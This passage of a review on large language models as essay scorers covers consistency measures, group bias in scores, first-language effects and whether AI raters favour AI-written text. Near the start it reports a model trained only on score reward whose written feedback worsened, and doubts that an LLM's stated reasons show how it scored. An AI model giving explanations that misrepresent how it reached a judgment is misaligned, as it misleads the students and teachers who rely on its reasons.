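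This model reached a QWK of 0.803, close to the 0.805 that Uto estimated for one more human rater. The feedback reward added almost nothing to its agreement, since a model rewarded only for its scores reached 0.802. But human evaluators preferred the full model's feedback to the score-only model's in 96% of pairs.

In 89% of pairs, the evaluators also judged the score-only model's feedback to be worse than that of the untrained model it started from. On one ASAP task, its QWK rose from 0.05 to above 0.83 during training, while the quality of its feedback improved briefly and then fell by about a third. A model can evidently learn to score more accurately while explaining its scores less well, which is further reason to doubt that an LLM's written reasons show how it arrived at a score.

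Like other trained systems, this one learned from hundreds of scored answers to the same questions the researchers used to test it. They did not test it on new questions, where it would probably lose part of its advantage over prompting.

### Scoring the same essay again

Researchers usually measure a model's consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which has two common versions. For absolute agreement,

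$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here the run variance reflects any tendency to score all the essays higher on one occasion than on another. The consistency version omits that term, so it measures only how well the essays keep their relative positions.

Rony and Tan (2025), in *Educational justice. Reliability and consistency of large language models*, had six older models score 26 essays by business students five times each. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and below 0.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with GPT-4o mini, two scores for the same essay could be expected to differ by up to 8.5 marks. The two most consistent models also agreed best with the human marks, but the researchers rate that agreement as only "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on an index with the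 same formula as QWK.

A consistent rater can be consistently wrong because repeated scoring reveals only the errors that change. Suppose a model's score for essay i on run t is

$$X_{it} = T_i + b_i + e_{it}$$

where T is the true score, b an error that the model repeats every time it reads that essay, and e a random error. If the model always undervalues essays with spelling mistakes, that belongs in b. Averaging many runs removes e but leaves b untouched, and the ICC counts b as a real difference between essays.

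A program that only counted words would have a perfect ICC because it would give an essay the same score every time. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, the random errors have a variance of 0.05, and the repeated errors are unrelated to true quality. If the repeated errors have a variance of 1, the ICC is 2/2.05, or 0.98, but the scores correlate with the true scores at only 0.70. If the variance of the repeated errors rises to 3, the ICC rises slightly to 0.99 while the correlation falls to 0.50.

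In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) describes using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 to mark handwritten papers from a real computer graphics exam at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which lets a model open files and run commands by itself. The exam was worth 20 marks and combined multiple-choice questions, short written answers and drawings, so it was not an essay test. Students answered in Arabic and English. The system divided most of the 60 papers among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes.

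A week later it marked 15 of the papers again in a new session. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.96 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.99), and the two totals differed by 0.78 marks on average. Yet both sets of marks were too generous by AlGhamdi's standard, the first by 1.18 marks and the second by about 1.36. Consistency also varied by question type, with an ICC of 0.92 for multiple choice, around 0.8 for written answers and 0.52 for drawings. The figure for drawings is imprecise because it is based on only 15 ratings.

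The study's headline figures, a correlation of 0.97 and an average error of 0.85 marks, come from 20 other papers and probably overstate the agreement. After comparing the two sets of marks, AlGhamdi raised eight of his own to match the model's and overruled seven of the model's. On the 15 papers that Claude marked twice, where he made no such changes, the average error in the first run was 1.45 marks. He was the only human marker and marked each paper once, so nobody knows whether his marks would have been as consistent as Claude's.

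Consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. AlGhamdi cites a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself, measured by a form of kappa, fell from 0.985 at a temperature of 0 to 0.750 at a temperature of 1. Xue and colleagues found no relationship between how consistent the models were and how closely they matched human scores.

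Tests within a week also miss changes that a company makes to its model. Pack and colleagues had four models score their essays twice, at least 90 days apart. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but according to Rony and Tan its agreement with human raters fell between the two rounds. A school that relies on a commercial model would need to keep some human-scored essays and periodically have the model rescore them.

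## Whether scoring errors fall unevenly on different groups of writers

A model that repeats the same error on a certain kind of essay will hurt some students more than others. If it takes off too many marks for missing articles ("a" and "the"), for example, it will mostly lower the scores of students whose first language has no articles, such as Japanese or Korean. Overall agreement with human raters can hide this, so researchers compare the errors group by group.

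### How to measure a gap between groups

The basic measure is the standardised mean difference, calculated separately for each group:

$$\text{gap}_g = \frac{\bar{m}_g - \bar{h}_g}{s_h}$$

Here m̄<sub>g</sub> and h̄<sub>g</sub> are the average model and human scores for group g, and s<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the human scores. ETS's limit for any group is 0.10 in either direction.

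Suppose a model scores 1,000 essays, 900 by group A and 100 by group B. In group A, 80% of its scores match the human score, 10% are a point too high and 10% are a point too low. In group B, half match and half are a point too low. The human and model scores each have a variance of 1.2.

| | Group A | Group B | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
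| Average gap in points | 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0 | −0.46 | −0.05 |

QWK for all the essays is 0.90. It would have been 0.92 if the model had scored group B as accurately as group A, so a serious error affecting a tenth of the writers lowers QWK by only 0.02. The model also meets ETS's limit of 0.15 for the overall average, and only the separate check on group B reveals the error.

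One group may score higher than another because it wrote better essays, so a gap in average scores is not by itself evidence of bias. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students was 0.71 standard deviations above its average for Black students. Human raters also scored the first group higher, so this gap alone does not show whether the model added any bias.

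The gap between model and human scores can mislead if the model compresses its scores. Suppose a model's score rises by only 0.6 points for each extra point in the human score, whoever wrote the essay. A group whose human scores average one point above everyone else's will then appear under-scored by 0.4 points relative to the other writers, although the model scores equally good essays alike. Researchers therefore also compare writers who got the same human score, either within score levels or with a regression that includes the human score, which gives what Huang and Wilson call the conditional score difference.

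Matching has its own weakness, because human scores contain chance error. If a share ρ of the variance in each group's human scores comes from true differences, the expected true score T of an essay with human score h is

$$E[T \mid h, g] = \rho h + (1-\rho)\mu_g$$

where μ<sub>g</sub> is the group's average. Suppose two groups average 4 and 3, and ρ is 0.8. Among essays with a human score of 3.5, the expected true scores are 3.6 in the stronger group and 3.4 in the weaker one. A perfect rater would therefore score the stronger group 0.2 points higher, and a matched comparison would wrongly report bias. Unmatched gaps can thus make a model look unfair to strong groups, and matched gaps can make it look unfair to weak ones.

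All these measures also assume that the human scores are fair. If raters score one group half a point too low, a model that copies them shows no gap, and a fair model looks half a point too generous to that group. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which is about peer review, cites preliminary evidence from 2020 that people rate the same scientific abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. Essay raters have training and a rubric, but they may still have this bias.

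### Race and ethnicity

In a June 2024 draft described by The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS tested GPT-4o on 13,121 PERSUADE essays. The model got the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples and no information about the writers. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the human raters. It scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (an average of 3.2, compared with 4.3). Johnson and Zhang said the extra penalty for Asian American students was not terribly large but should not be ignored.

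Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average, while GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above it. Score compression could explain the difference. A model that shrank all differences in human scores by a third, regardless of the writer's group, would produce the same result. GPT-4o did avoid the top of the scale, giving a 6 to three essays, while human raters gave a 6 to 732. These averages are not enough to tell whether GPT-4o also scored Asian American students lower than other students with the same human score.

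Burleigh and colleagues found no such penalty for Asian and Pacific Islander students when GPT-4o scored about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0. These students were one of only two groups for whom the model's average score did not differ significantly from the human average. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that had received that score, which probably corrected much of the severity that Johnson and Zhang saw.

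Burleigh and colleagues call the bias minimal, but they treated only differences of at least 0.5 standard deviations as practically significant. That threshold is five times ETS's limit, so the bias they call minimal could include gaps that ETS would flag. They also did not match students on human scores, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

Older programs sometimes erred in the other direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater scored TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. A BERT system from 2021 also scored Asian American students' reading answers higher than people did. The direction of the gap appears to depend on the system and the task.

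### Whether a model can tell who wrote an essay

A model might score a group differently because it detects the writers' group from their prose. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) looked for signs of this in XLNet, a language model they had fine-tuned to score essays. They found that they could predict writers' demographic groups from the model's internal representations of the essays, according to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025). This shows that the representations contained demographic information, but not that the scores depended on it.

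Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and score the essay using three scored examples as a guide. It guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, and about 92% of those guesses were right.

GPT-4o guessed the writer's first language for nearly every essay, with an average accuracy of 82%. But about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. GPT-4o did better than that rule (86% against 75%) only on the essays about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

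The scoring results differed little by gender. The gap between native and non-native speakers depended on whether GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's language background. When it had, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had not, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias is linked to the model's ability to recognise non-native speakers. A simpler explanation is that the comparison exaggerates the difference in language between the two groups. The writers GPT-4o identified are the non-native speakers whose English looks least native and the native speakers whose English looks most native. Models often score grammar more harshly than people do, so the same gap could appear even if the model never classified writers as native or non-native. Average error also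 doesn't show whether the non-native speakers' scores were too high or too low.

Race seems harder to infer. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) report in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* that LLMs struggled to predict it from essays.

### First language and English learners

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest study of first-language bias. Gayed fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 TOEFL essays and had it score all of TOEFL11, which has 1,100 essays from each language group. None of the essay questions had appeared in the training data. QWK was 0.70 overall and varied little between questions.

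The model gives scores in half points from 0 to 5, but the public data has only three bands, so Gayed compared the model's average scores for different groups within each band. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in all three bands. The gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. Of the essays that ETS had rated high, the model put 48% of those by Japanese speakers in the medium band, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

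The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed suggests that European writers may really have been nearer the top of each band, or that the model may have responded to features of their writing that the rubric does not reward.

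The figures for all 11 groups give some support to the first explanation. If each band is counted as its middle score, a group's average human score correlates at about 0.92 with how far the model scored its writers above or below the average for their band. The model scored Hindi speakers, a strong group, above the average for their bands and Arabic speakers, a weak group, below it. Matching on wide bands and noisy scores would produce this pattern without any bias.

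The size of this effect is harder to judge. If 80% of the variance in each group's official scores comes from true differences, even a perfect rater would show a gap of about 0.15 points between the European and East Asian groups in the medium band, roughly half the gap Gayed found. The rest may be bias. ETS's original half-point scores would allow a better test, but they are not public.

Other findings about writers' first languages conflict. Gayed describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored speakers of all four languages tested more leniently than human raters did, especially German speakers. Some of their comparisons within a score level had as few as four essays. Yang and colleagues report that Yancey and colleagues, in the Duolingo study, found no significant difference in GPT-4's bias by first language or gender.

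*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) took a different approach, testing two open models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, on the same answers rewritten in another style. Qwen consistently scored essays with non-native phrasing or informal language lower than humans did. This design rules out differences in content, but the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.32 to 0.34 across all subjects, so both models were poor raters in general.

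Huang and Wilson tested the newest models in these group comparisons, two of them from 2025. English language learners wrote about 40% of the children's essays in their study. With the fullest prompt, every system agreed with human raters less closely on the learners' essays:

| System | QWK, English learners | QWK, other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Project Essay Grade (trained system) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
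| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

QWK may be lower for learners partly because their essays varied less in quality. The trained system's average error was 0.69 points larger for learners, on a scale from 6 to 30. None of the three LLMs had a significantly larger average error for learners. When essays were matched on human scores, however, being a learner explained an additional 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the LLMs' errors, a significant but small amount. None of the studies of race or first language described here tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 or any later model.

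### Whether the samples are large enough

A study can find no significant gap simply because it has too few writers from one group. If model and human scores correlate at r and have the same spread, the smallest difference between two groups' gaps that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{2(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

in standard deviations, where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of essays from each group. With r at 0.70, the studies compare as follows:

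| Comparison | Essays in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, smallest essay set | 26 and 849 | 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues, largest essay set | 374 and 1,124 | 0.13 |
| Huang and Wilson | about 216 and 325 | 0.19 |
| Gayed, any two languages | 1,100 and 1,100 | 0.09 |

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 between two groups of equal size would take about 940 essays from each. Only Gayed's study could detect a difference that small, and only before its essays were divided into bands. Five of Yang and colleagues' six essay sets had 60 or fewer non-native writers, so the results for individual sets provide little evidence about small gaps.

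### Stating the student's group in the prompt

Some researchers keep a text the same and change only what they tell the model about its supposed author, so the quality of the writing cannot explain a change in the score. This tests how the model responds to a label, but not whether it scores real groups fairly when it sees only their essays.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr, who gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same writing with different descriptions of an eighth-grade student. The scores changed with the student's stated race, social class and type of school. Hardy's one-word experiment on race used the same idea and ran each prompt once.

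*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a conference paper from March 2026, found that giving models demographic details about the writers mostly raised scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored writing by 652 American adolescents on a 100-point scale, with and without these details and a rubric. Adding the details raised scores by 2.2 points on average, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.0. With both, scores were about the same as with neither.

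The paper's results do not support well its suggestion that newer models may inflate scores for marginalised groups to appear fair. Without a rubric, the details raised White students' scores by 1.7 points and Hispanic students' scores by 1.8, and did not significantly change Black students' scores. The researchers also made up the students' religion and social class, because the original data did not include them.

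Labels can also change the reasons a model gives. *Beyond the Score*, presented in April 2026, reports that demographic details often led models to give formal structure more weight than emotional depth or cultural expression.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different ways of signalling the same demographic group had different effects on LLMs, so results obtained with one type of signal may not hold for another.

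Trained systems can also respond to demographic labels. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) added details such as "economically disadvantaged" to essays scored by a smaller version of BERT, and the model's scores for some groups rose. A school can avoid these effects by leaving such details out of the prompt, but this doesn't remove any bias in how a model responds to the writing itself.

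### Whether models favour machine-written essays

Students who write with an LLM would have an advantage if LLM raters preferred machine-written text. A higher score is not enough to show such a preference, since the machine's essay may be better. The comparison has to allow for how human raters scored both kinds of essay:

$$\text{preference} = (\bar{m}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{h}_{\text{AI}}) - (\bar{m}_{\text{student}} - \bar{h}_{\text{student}})$$

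*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) is the clearest test of whether AI markers favour AI-written essays. Human markers gave nearly the same average to student essays (66.2) and AI-written ones (66.4), but the AI markers gave the AI-written essays significantly lower marks in almost every condition. The average gap between AI and human marks was also larger for the AI-written essays, by 5.4 marks in one condition, though this figure doesn't measure how much lower the AI markers scored them.

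*GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found no bias towards GPT-written answers in GPT-4's rankings. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM scoring favoured GPT-written text over human writing, though it does not give the size of the effect. The studies used different models and tasks, and a model might also treat its own writing differently from another model's.

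Human raters may not be neutral either. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. GPTZero, an AI-writing detector, flagged only 68% of the suspected essays as AI-generated, so some applicants who wrote their own essays may also have lost marks. If the human scores in a study contain this penalty, an impartial model will appear to favour machine-written essays.
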